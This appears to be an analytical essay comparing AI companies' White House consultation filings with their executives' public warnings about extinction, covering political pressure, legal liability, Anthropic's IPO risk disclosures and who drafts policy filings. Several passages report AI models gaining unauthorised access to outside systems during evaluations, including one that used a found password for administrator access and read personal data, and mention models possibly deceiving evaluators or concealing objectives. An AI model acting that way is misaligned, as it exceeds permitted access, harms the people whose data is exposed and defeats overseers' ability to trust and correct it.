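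Later that week, Anthropic's chief executive told the Axios summit that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, spoke at the same event and described the race with China as a "business strategy" (Axios, 2025). The chief executive's decision to give his estimate there suggests that Anthropic was not trying to hide his fears from the administration.

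### What frankness cost

If any company expected trouble for talking about catastrophe, it was right. On 14 October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic on X of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", in response to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about his fear of the systems the company was building.

Amodei replied a week later in a public statement. He stressed how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on, pointed to the company's work for the Defense Department, and said he fully agreed with recent remarks by Vance about getting the benefits of AI while limiting its harms. He also defended the company's support for California's transparency law. The reply is a fairly clear case of a company adjusting its emphasis for the administration.

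Anthropic's relationship with the administration got worse in 2026. Negotiations between the company and the Pentagon had collapsed by late March, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). In June the government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, saying that people could get around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It said officials had not shown that the models posed any unique threat, according to Omni's *Anthropicbråk blåser liv i kongressens AI-debatt*, which draws on Politico's reporting. In that dispute, the government was warning about the risk. Neither episode is good evidence that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its own warnings.

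On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Edelson (2026), in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*, described the dismissal as a sharp attack on Amodei and other executives who wanted regulation. The Los Angeles Times reported that Trump also called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China.

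Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei on 5 October to ask how Anthropic could invite Americans to buy its shares while warning that its product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". He objected to Amodei's 25 percent estimate and to a prediction by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10 percent. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno wanted Amodei to emphasise national security instead. Anthropic had already recast its warnings in terms of national security in its filing 19 months earlier.

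Moreno also called AI "super intelligence" throughout, because Trump had ordered federal agencies to rename the technology. Companies that use the term in future filings may only be following the government's style, so counting its uses will no longer show whether they have become more candid.

Later that month, lawmakers and White House advisers complained to Axios that AI executives had become a political liability. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that the executives alternated between predicting prosperity and doom, sometimes within a single appearance. She wrote that even officials who favour AI wished its founders would keep quiet and build their products safely.

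In the same article, officials also complained that Amodei had met Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on 8 October and the public the next day. One official said the company had been "hiding the ball". Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete.

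These officials wanted prompt reports of actual incidents and fewer forecasts of disaster, and it is reasonable to want both. But those preferences give a company good reason to write about tests and incidents and leave out extinction, even if its leaders sincerely fear it.

Most of these attacks came after the 2025 filings, so those attacks can't have caused the companies to write as they did. They are better evidence that the companies had judged the administration correctly. The attacks also followed public statements, so a mild filing gave Anthropic little protection. Sacks attacked the company seven months after it sent the White House a document that didn't mention extinction or misalignment.

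### A more worried administration in 2026

Trump officials grew more worried about AI during 2026, which allows another test. If the companies had been holding back to suit officials, they should have spoken more freely after that change. By May, the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* observed that what Sacks had once mocked as the "doomer industrial complex" now included a growing number of federal agencies and Trump officials.

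OpenAI did become more forthcoming. In June, Trump signed an order suggesting that companies share new models with the government for 30 days before release. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that Altman was at the Capitol the next day, promoting proposals that included mandatory review. By August, AI companies were "flooding Washington with competing blueprints for superintelligence", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). OpenAI had left superintelligence out of both its 2025 filings.

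The timing fits the hypothesis that the companies wrote for the Trump administration, but they had also learned more about the danger by then. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, which would have been a reason to speak up under any president.

Other evidence from the same months points to plain commercial interest. In May the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, drafted a plan for 60 days of compulsory government evaluations, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users. The government could have blocked a model whose risks it found unacceptable. Officials made the scheme voluntary after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, according to press reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal cited in an October letter. 李 describes the letter in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*.

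If those reports are right, the companies resisted a strict rule even when officials had become open to one. That doesn't show what they told officials about the danger, because a company can believe AI is very dangerous and still object to a 135-day process. Warren and Blumenthal also asked for the companies' answers to a 31-question survey that the same office had reportedly sent to the industry. Those answers would be an unusually good test of whether the companies tailor what they say to the officials they are addressing, since they wrote them for officials who were already worried, and not for the public.

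### Whom the filings had to satisfy

In September 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who had signed both of the company's 2025 filings, said the country needed "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Of OpenAI's requests, this was the most awkward for Trump, who did not want such regulation, but other officials were also listening.

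A company that wanted to please Washington in late 2026 would have struggled to know whether to say more or less about extinction. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting proposals to regulate AI models. Senator Ted Cruz, who had held the friendly hearing on winning the AI race in 2025, now called the subject "scary stuff". Representative Ro Khanna publicly asked Amodei to state his probability of doom, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

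The executives kept warning about AI risk after the October rebukes. On 30 November, Amodei called for the government to have the power to temporarily halt dangerous models, and for developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* noted that Democrats had by then won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, which made safety laws more likely. The timing therefore shows that pressure from the White House had not silenced the three men, but not that they were indifferent to politics.

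The companies therefore probably did not use the filings to hide their views from the administration. Officials could read the executives' essays like anyone else, and several angrily quoted them. OpenAI sent its October 2025 filing 13 days after Sacks attacked Anthropic for fear-mongering, then published a warning about superintelligence ten days later. If it had feared the administration learning its views, it would have held back that warning too.

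More likely, the companies wrote for the staff who had to turn requests into policy and defend them to their superiors. The call for comments said that the government might reuse what respondents sent, so a well-chosen sentence could end up in the plan. In March 2025, a sympathetic official could have argued for testing models for biological weapons risks, but a month after Vance's speech, it would have been harder to justify testing on the grounds that AI might escape human control.

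Anthropic has come close to describing this practice in its work with Congress. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that in drafting its 2026 bill the company kept in mind that some members had "deep reservations" about any law that did not also limit regulation. He was explaining Anthropic's policy requests and did not say that it had toned down its account of the danger. But the same consideration would lead a company to defend the AI Safety Institute as a place for national security testing, as Anthropic did in March 2025, and to discuss its chief executive's larger fear with other audiences.

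## Does fear of legal liability keep risk claims out of filings?

Fear of liability probably explains only a small part of the gap between the filings and executives' public statements. A lawyer has a reason to cut a warning from a consultation filing, because no law requires it and it could help someone sue the company later. But courts can use an executive's interview or essay in much the same way, and executives kept giving interviews and publishing essays. The filings also contain some admissions about weapons that would help a plaintiff more than a general remark about extinction. And when Anthropic prepared to sell shares in 2026, under laws that penalize companies for omitting risks, it told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

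### How a warning could help a plaintiff

Suppose a company tells the government in 2025 that its models may soon help people make chemical weapons. Two years later, someone uses one of those models to make a poison gas and releases it in a railway station. The survivors sue the company for negligence, and the case might go as follows:

1. The survivors have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which depends partly on whether it could have foreseen this kind of harm.
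2. The company argues that nobody could have predicted the attack.
3. The survivors' lawyer produces the 2025 filing, which suggests that the harm was foreseeable and that the company had in fact foreseen it.
4. The jury considers punitive damages. In California, for example, it can award them if the company consciously disregarded other people's safety, and the filing is evidence that the company knew of the danger.

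AI companies worry about such lawsuits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic said people could sue it over harm caused by its models, and that the whole insurance industry might lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophe. A company that can't insure itself has a strong reason to be careful about what it writes.

But this mechanism works much better for specific warnings than for a warning about extinction. Foreseeability concerns the kind of harm that happened, so a statement that AI might kill everyone would do little to help the survivors in the example. A judge could also keep the statement from the jury if it seemed likely to frighten jurors more than inform them.

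Even if a company leaves a warning out of a filing, plaintiffs can usually demand internal emails and test results to show what it knew. These are likely to be far more detailed than any filing. Silence can even add to the company's legal exposure, because a seller may be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew about. In the blog post *Anthropic's IPO and AI's reckoning with scale*, jamieclaw (2026) expects publicly traded AI companies to face failure-to-warn claims and calls a Florida suit against OpenAI a preview. But a warning to the White House would be a weak defence against such a claim, since customers rarely read consultation filings.

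### Interviews and essays as evidence

Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered as evidence that it is true. Under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an opposing party's own statements don't count as hearsay. A plaintiff can therefore use what a company said, and what its employees said about matters within their jobs while they worked there. That includes a chief executive discussing his company's products. The rule applies equally to filings, blog posts and podcasts.

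Elon Musk's 2024 complaint against OpenAI quoted a line about the threat to humanity's existence from a 2015 blog post by Altman, the same line Senator Blumenthal had read to Altman in 2023. Musk argued that OpenAI had abandoned its founding promises, and used the line to show what Altman had professed to believe. The lawsuit shows that an old blog post can end up in a complaint, but because Musk did not claim that AI had injured him, it doesn't test whether such a warning would make a company liable for harm.

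Spoken remarks may do a company more legal harm than written ones. In a November 2025 interview, Anderson Cooper suggested to Amodei that AI was an experiment whose effects nobody fully knew. "I think it is an experiment," Amodei replied, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*. In an injury trial, that answer could hurt Anthropic more than almost anything in its consultation filings. The executives had already created most of the legal exposure, so leaving the warnings out of filings removed little of it.

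A filing is somewhat better evidence against a company than an interview, because the company can't easily claim that it misspoke in a document it drafted for officials. But the same is true of long essays and the companies' own technical documents. In one risk report, Anthropic examines whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might deceive the people evaluating it. The company's scaling policy sets out what the whole industry would have to do to keep "catastrophic risks reliably low". A company that was very afraid of creating written evidence would be unlikely to publish either document. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's November 2025 post about "potentially catastrophic" risks, which was published under the company's own name.

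### The law on consultation filings

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and a consultation filing is a form of petition. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not forbid railroads from running a publicity campaign for laws against their trucking competitors, even though the railroads had deceived the public. Later decisions extended this protection to companies that petition agencies and courts.

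The protection mainly covers the act of petitioning. In *Pennington* (1965), the Court noted that a judge could still admit evidence of a company's lobbying if it helped to prove something else. So a company generally faces no liability for asking the White House for weak rules, but the survivors in the example might be able to show the jury what the company wrote. A federal appeals court also held in 2009, when tobacco companies tried to rely on the protection, that it does not cover deliberate fraud.

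Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that constitutional protection can also be slow and uncertain. The government designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute was about military use of the models, not warnings of extinction, but other companies could reasonably conclude that winning a free-speech argument in one court may not end their trouble with the government.

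Section 1001, the federal false-statements law, generally doesn't apply when a company leaves risks out of a voluntary filing. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models, or about how they manage that risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers.

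SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
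- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 goes further than a ban on lying because it also covers statements that are literally true but misleading. The clause isn't limited to a particular audience, so it seems to cover filings to federal agencies, although a company might argue that the First Amendment protects those. If a company's tests showed that its model could evade control, and the company told a federal agency that foreign spies were the only serious danger from its models, it might break the law. It probably wouldn't break the law if it discussed only spies and didn't mention control, as long as it didn't claim to be giving a full account. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

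SB 53 requires developers to publish some information about catastrophic risk, but not to repeat it in federal consultations. It took effect after the 2025 filings, so it can't explain their content. It gives companies a reason to avoid false reassurance in later filings, but they can do that by not discussing risk at all.

### Why selling shares reverses the incentive

Before a company first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO), it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that discusses the main risks of investing. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the filing contains a false statement about something important or leaves out an important fact that the rules required. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors, the executives who sign the statement and the banks that underwrite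 the sale can also be liable, unless they investigated carefully enough.

Another statute protects companies that make cautious forecasts in some settings, but not in IPOs, so lawyers working on an IPO have good reason to add risks to the document.

| Document | Legal danger in leaving out a serious risk | Legal danger in including it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation filing | Very little, unless the rest of the filing becomes misleading | Plaintiffs may use it to show what the company knew |
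| Interview or essay | Very little | The same |
| Annual report | Investors can sue over half-truths, and the SEC can act if the company breaks its disclosure rules | The same |
| Registration statement | Buyers can sue over the omission itself | The same |

If fear of liability kept the extinction warning out of consultation filings, we would expect a company whose leaders believe the warning to include it in documents where omitting it is legally riskier than including it. Anthropic's registration statement, filed publicly on 26 October, is such a document, and it includes the warning (Anthropic, 2026).

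### What Anthropic told investors

In the central passage, Anthropic says that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies develop and run them without enough safeguards and oversight. It says the danger is greatest if people misuse, replicate or weaponise the systems, or let them act with great autonomy, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Nolan reports that Anthropic acknowledged this concern exists even "within our organization".

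Anthropic also wrote that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Because its models already write much of its code and do some of its safety research, it said, a misaligned model could undermine that research or corrupt the training of its successors. It added that it might become less able to measure how well its models are aligned as they got better at concealing their objectives.

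*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed actual incidents in which four of its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic had a legal reason to be specific. US appeals courts have allowed investors to sue Alphabet and Facebook (now Meta) for presenting privacy failures as mere possibilities after they had happened.

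In its March 2025 filing to the White House, by contrast, Anthropic mentioned neither extinction nor misalignment. The comparison is imperfect because 19 months separate the two documents, and Anthropic learned a good deal about its models in between. Still, the registration statement shows that a formal document full of legal language can include the warning. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names two outside law firms as well as the company's own staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* reported that a draft leaked in September already contained the warning, so it remained through at least a month of revision.

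The lawyers probably let the formal warning stand because Amodei's public statements made it legally riskier to leave out. He had publicly put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. An investor who lost money after an AI disaster could have asked why the company had not disclosed a risk that its chief executive discussed on television. No comparable rule required Anthropic's consultation filings to be consistent with what he said.

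### Comparisons with SpaceX, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI

Anthropic gave 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risk factors, or about 28 percent. Wang and Soni of Reuters counted around 38 pages of risk factors in the 277-page main body of the prospectus from SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. That is about 14 percent, or half of Anthropic's share. The comparison is rough because Reuters left out the back matter of SpaceX's document, while the 335 pages seem to cover all of Anthropic's document. If so, counting both documents the same way would widen the gap.

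These shares don't measure how much each company wrote about dangerous AI. Anthropic's 93 pages also cover data centres, dependence on a few large customers, staff it might lose and the dispute with the Pentagon. Mills reports that Anthropic's risk section had 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Facebook's (now Meta's) 2012 IPO filing. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and has no comparable reason to discuss human extinction, had 50,400. The content of the warnings is therefore much better evidence than their length.

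The content of Anthropic's risk factors does stand out. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes." By that account, SpaceX, which had gone public only months earlier, did not go as far, although Musk has often warned that AI might destroy humanity. This may be partly because AI is only one of SpaceX's businesses.

Alphabet and Meta were already public companies, so the relevant documents are their annual reports. Their reports for 2024 are a good comparison with what they told the White House, because both came out within about six weeks of the deadline for the AI Action Plan filings. In the reports, the companies warned investors that AI could produce harmful or inaccurate content, discriminate against people and infringe copyright, among other problems, but not that it might cause human extinction. The companies have probably not warned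 of extinction in later reports either, since Wang and Soni wrote in September 2026 that "few, if any" public companies had issued such a warning.

Meta's silence is consistent with the views of its leaders. Alphabet's silence is more informative because Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, whose leaders signed the extinction statement. Alphabet left the warning out of both its White House filing and its annual report, even though it had more legal reason to include the warning in the annual report. This suggests that something other than fear of making an admission kept the warning out of both documents.

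Alphabet could reply that shareholders don't need to be told about human extinction, because extinction would make every other investment worthless too. The law is also less strict for annual reports than for IPOs. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the main anti-fraud rule lets investors sue over half-truths but not pure omissions. So securities law makes an extinction warning more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Anthropic's warning depended partly on the law and partly on the kind of company it was.

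OpenAI would be the most useful addition to this comparison. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, but Altman has since signalled that it would not go ahead because of mounting safety risks. The filing was still confidential on 11 November, when *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) described an OpenAI listing in early 2027 as possible. If OpenAI does list, it must publish its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Researchers could then compare a draft from June 2026 with what Altman and the company said publicly that month.

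### Why risk factors are an imperfect guide to belief

A company can list a risk without thinking it likely. SEC rules don't require a probability for each risk, and naming a remote danger costs much less than facing a lawsuit for omitting it. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The SEC doesn't vouch for these disclosures, and Anthropic states on the cover page of its prospectus that the commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

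AI's dangers can also help sell shares. Boston 25 News observed that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, because the company presents itself as the responsible developer. A technology that might threaten humanity is presumably also powerful enough to make a lot of money. On its offering website, Anthropic emphasised cures for major diseases and faster economic growth "if managed well", and put the detailed warnings in the prospectus.

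The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing understates the danger. He complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. The wording Nolan reported partly supports him, because Anthropic described a concern within the company instead of simply saying it believed AI might destroy humanity.

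In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that there were "literally trillions of dollars per year" to be made with AI, and Axios reported his concern that this would tempt the industry's leaders to minimise the risks. By November, Anthropic was asking investors to value it at about $1 trillion. It therefore had a strong commercial reason to reassure them, which competed with the legal pressure to disclose risks. Anthropic described the same danger, loss of control, in milder language in its registration statement than Amodei did in his essay of 12 September. The statement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's advisers considered the risk serious enough to disclose, but weaker evidence of how likely anyone at the company thinks it is.

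The website The State of AI argued in September that Anthropic had unusually little to lose by discussing existential risk, because doing so set it apart from its rivals, and that the registration statement would be a harder test. Anthropic largely passed that test by repeating the warning in a document for which its directors are legally responsible. But by then it would have been hard to withdraw the warning without attracting attention.

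### What executives may say during a share offering

Securities law also restricts what a company says outside its prospectus. Before the public filing, a company generally may not offer its shares to the public, and the SEC counts publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. After the filing, written offers must follow the legal form of a prospectus. If a company breaks these rules, buyers may be able to demand their money back. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO, and Google had to add the text to its prospectus.

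People call this the quiet period, and Anthropic's official notices show its effects. In June 2026, Anthropic announced its confidential submission in two short paragraphs. It cited the SEC rule that permits such notices and did not mention the benefits or dangers of AI. Its October notice contained little more.

Anthropic's executives still spoke publicly about AI risk despite the rules. Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down in September, between the confidential submission and the public filing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That month, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as quoted by The State of AI. A spokesperson responding to another researcher's resignation told reporters that AI would bring "enormous benefits and unprecedented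 risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and 12 days later Amodei asked in an essay for the government to have the power to halt dangerous models. Many companies would still have been keeping quiet, since lawyers often advise restraint for 25 days after trading begins. Anthropic's lawyers may have tolerated the essay because writing about public policy is not normally an offer of shares.

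These restrictions can't explain the consultation filings of 2023 or March 2025, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had begun an offering then. They could matter more for filings submitted during an IPO, because investors could compare those filings with the prospectus.

### Where legal caution fits the evidence

Legal caution explains OpenAI's and Google's filings better than Anthropic's, because OpenAI and Google both asked for limits on liability in March 2025. OpenAI wanted some liability protection for companies that worked with the government, and Google argued that developers should not be responsible for their customers' misuse of a model. A company that wants the law to limit its liability has an obvious reason not to mention that its product might kill a very large number of people. That reason would apply even if no plaintiff ever used the filing in court, because it concerns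 the law the company hopes to get.

Caution may also explain hedged phrases such as OpenAI's "significant risks to public safety" in 2023. Even a mildly worried lawyer might recommend a vaguer sentence when leaving a claim out has almost no downside and including it carries a small risk.

But Anthropic's March 2025 filing contradicts the idea that companies leave out risk claims for fear of creating evidence. A specific claim about a named product should carry the most legal risk, because a plaintiff could connect it to a particular injury. Yet Anthropic included its finding about Claude 3.7 Sonnet and biological weapons and left out Amodei's much more general fear for humanity. If the company had been trying to reduce its liability, it would more likely have cut the finding about Claude.

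Anthropic's future consultation filings will be easier to interpret because the company has now acknowledged existential risk in a public registration statement. Leaving that acknowledgment out of a consultation filing would give it almost no further legal protection, so fear of liability would be an unlikely reason for the omission.

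## Who writes the filings, and who speaks about extinction?

At OpenAI and Google, former political operatives and lawyers run dealings with governments, including the filings, while the gravest warnings about AI come mostly from chief executives and scientists. This division probably explains some of the filings' wording. It doesn't explain why Anthropic left loss of control out of its 2025 filing, because its head of policy was a co-founder who has written about his own fear of AI. Chief executives are still responsible for what their companies file, since they choose their policy chiefs and can overrule them.

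### The people in charge of policy

Chris Lehane signed both filings OpenAI sent to the White House in 2025. He had worked in the Clinton White House and run policy at Airbnb, and was on OpenAI's executive team, according to Tanna (2024), in *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports*. Lapowsky's profile of him, *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, draws on interviews with 18 people. She reports that he advised Altman as a consultant when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, joined the company in early 2024, and took over policy that August. His predecessor, Anna Makanju, was a former Obama administration official and Meta executive.

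Anthropic's March 2025 filing is on company letterhead and opens without naming a sender. Jack Clark, a co-founder and former technology journalist, led policy that year and used the title "Co-Founder and Head of Policy" in written answers to a House committee in September 2025.

Google and Meta also filed as companies, so the head of the department is the best guide to who was responsible. Kent Walker, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor, ran it at Google, and Joel Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, ran it at Meta.

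| Company | Responsible for policy in 2025 | Background | Position in the company | Main public warnings about extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chris Lehane, who signed both filings | Politics and corporate campaigns | Member of the executive team | Sam Altman |
| Anthropic | Jack Clark | Journalism and AI policy | Co-founder | Dario Amodei |
| Google | Kent Walker | Law | Executive at the parent company, outside Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, of Google DeepMind |
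| Meta | Joel Kaplan | Law and politics | Chief global affairs officer | None |

The policy chief who signs a filing may not have written all of it. Lehane signed OpenAI's March 2025 filing, but several of its sentences are nearly identical to ones in Altman's February essay, so Altman wrote at least part of the text. The two men's roles overlapped more than the table suggests.

Lehane seems to speak about AI in much the same way to everyone. In January 2026 he published an "AI populist" agenda in which, according to Lapowsky, he called AI "a basic right" and argued that the United States "must continue to outcompete China". Both themes would fit easily into either of the filings he signed. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in April he asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric, while some of them were facing personal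 attacks. Lehane might share the executives' fears and still think it unwise to frighten people. But if he drafted the filings the way he speaks, he didn't have to hide anything to leave out extinction.

However, Lehane's own preferences can't have determined everything OpenAI said. He also led its communications team for most of 2026, after the previous head left in January (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*). During those months, OpenAI's public statements about its own systems became graver. Lehane delivered both the 2025 request for a voluntary partnership with the government and the 2026 call for mandatory rules, so the shift must reflect a change in the company's position rather than in its staff.

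### Does the gap shrink when a founder runs policy?

If the gap between filings and executives' public statements exists because different people write the filings, it should be smaller at companies where founders or researchers run policy. These people are more likely to share the chief executive's fears, and they can defend an alarming sentence when a colleague wants to cut it. Anthropic should therefore have a smaller gap than Google, whose policy staff work for the parent company while its best-known AI scientists work at a laboratory in London.

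The scores below are a rough check of how each text describes each source of danger, from 0 (no mention) to 3 (a threat to humanity). They are approximate judgements about documents from March and April 2025. The public statements are Amodei's talk at the Council on Foreign Relations and Google DeepMind's paper on severe harm.

| Company and danger | Public statement | Filing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
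| Anthropic, weapons | 2 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| Google, weapons | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic, loss of control | 3 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Google, loss of control | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The prediction is fairly accurate on weapons. Anthropic told officials what its own model could do to help someone develop a biological weapon, while Google asked the government to work out which capabilities might be dangerous. Anthropic also defined powerful AI and gave a date for it, and Google did neither.

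The prediction mostly fails on loss of control. Anthropic scores above 0 only if one counts its single request for a study of "control" over agentic models. Yet Clark was a founder, and he wrote publicly about his fear that October. The more natural reading is that someone who shared the fear decided the filing was the wrong place for it. Clark may instead have become more worried between March and October, or he may never have read the filing closely, though a head of policy presumably approves a submission to the White House.

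Platformer saw Anthropic's filing this way at the time, comparing the company to a dog owner "hiding a pill inside a spoonful of peanut butter". The comparison implies that Anthropic's drafters knew what they were leaving out. If so, having a founder in charge of policy changed how much technical detail officials received, but not whether they received the central warning.

Four companies can't support much of a general claim, and only three can be compared here, because Meta's leaders have given no extinction warning for its filings to omit. Suppose a founder's influence over policy had no effect on the gap between filings and public statements. If we ranked the three companies by influence and by gap, the rankings would still match perfectly by luck about 17 percent of the time, since there are only six possible orders. The actual match isn't perfect, because the companies barely differ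 on loss of control.

Anthropic and Google differ in many ways besides who runs policy. Anthropic is much younger, sells only AI, and presents itself to customers as the careful developer. Any of these might make its filings franker. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a chief executive who wants officials to hear about danger may be more inclined to put a co-founder in charge of policy.

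A better comparison is between one company's filings before and after it changes its policy chief, as OpenAI did. In June 2023, when Makanju led policy, OpenAI told the Commerce Department about misalignment and supported licensing. Its 2025 filings, under Lehane, mentioned neither. A former Biden official told Lapowsky that Makanju was "a straight shooter" who "genuinely cared about AI safety", though he had not worked directly with Lehane.

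This supports the idea that the policy chief matters, but the presidency also changed hands in the same period, and Altman's own essays became more optimistic. OpenAI's 2023 filing had also already described the danger only as "significant risks to public safety" in the same weeks that Altman signed the extinction statement. Lehane hadn't yet joined the company, so he can't have caused that.

### OpenAI's researchers and its policy team

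Several former OpenAI employees have described a growing distance between its researchers and its policy staff. The most detailed account comes from one who told Lapowsky anonymously that, before Lehane joined, OpenAI's staff were high-minded intellectuals who took the mission seriously. After the *New Yorker* described Lehane's part in the cryptocurrency industry's campaign against unfriendly politicians, some of them were stunned to learn he was their colleague.

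The clearest disagreement was over SB 1047, a California safety bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, opposed it in August 2024, but some long-serving staff thought it was fairly light, and a group of them signed an open letter supporting it in early September. The former employee told Lapowsky that the policy team "had gone too far off leash" and was attacking bills that people inside the company supported.

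Two other former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had already gone further in public. They wrote to the bill's author that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith", Fortune (2024) reported. They had left OpenAI by then, so they could judge its motives only from outside.

Kwon also sent staff a note encouraging them to sign the open letter if they wanted to. A company trying to hide its researchers' views from Californian officials would be very unlikely to do that. OpenAI also says it opposed the bill before Lehane took over policy. The episode shows that OpenAI's leaders knew some of its researchers disagreed with the company's official position and kept that position anyway.

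Miles Brundage, the best-known policy researcher to have left OpenAI, led a team that thought about policies to help both the company and society, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote that the limits on what he could publish "have become too much".

The following March, Brundage accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" in a new company post about its approach to safety, which discussed the 2019 release of GPT-2. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported the accusation on 7 March, six days before OpenAI filed its response to the AI Action Plan RFI. Brundage was one of the people most likely to have argued for a sentence on misalignment, but he was criticising the company from outside by the time Lehane signed the response.

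Brundage complained about research papers and a blog post, not consultation filings. His complaints show that he found OpenAI restrictive and sometimes inaccurate, but not that anyone removed a warning from a draft. Tom Cunningham's complaint doesn't show that either. Lapowsky reports that Cunningham, an economic researcher who left in 2025, complained in his farewell message that the economics team was becoming an advocacy arm for OpenAI. If he was right, research results were moving closer to the policy team's message, which is a different problem from researchers and policy staff failing to talk to each other.

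OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told Lapowsky that the company relies on "technical input in forming our policy positions" and defended the economics team's work as rigorous. Both statements could be true even if researchers had no say over how a filing described the danger, because a policy team can ask a researcher to check a claim about chips without asking what the filing leaves out.

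### Dissent by current staff

In October 2025, Nathan Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate supporters of California's SB 53. Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small non-profit that had worked on the bill, said that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home. The company demanded his communications about the bill, among other things. He told Fortune (2025) that he had waited to speak publicly until the bill became law because he didn't want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill's merits. He spoke up partly because Lehane had claimed that OpenAI "worked to improve" the bill.

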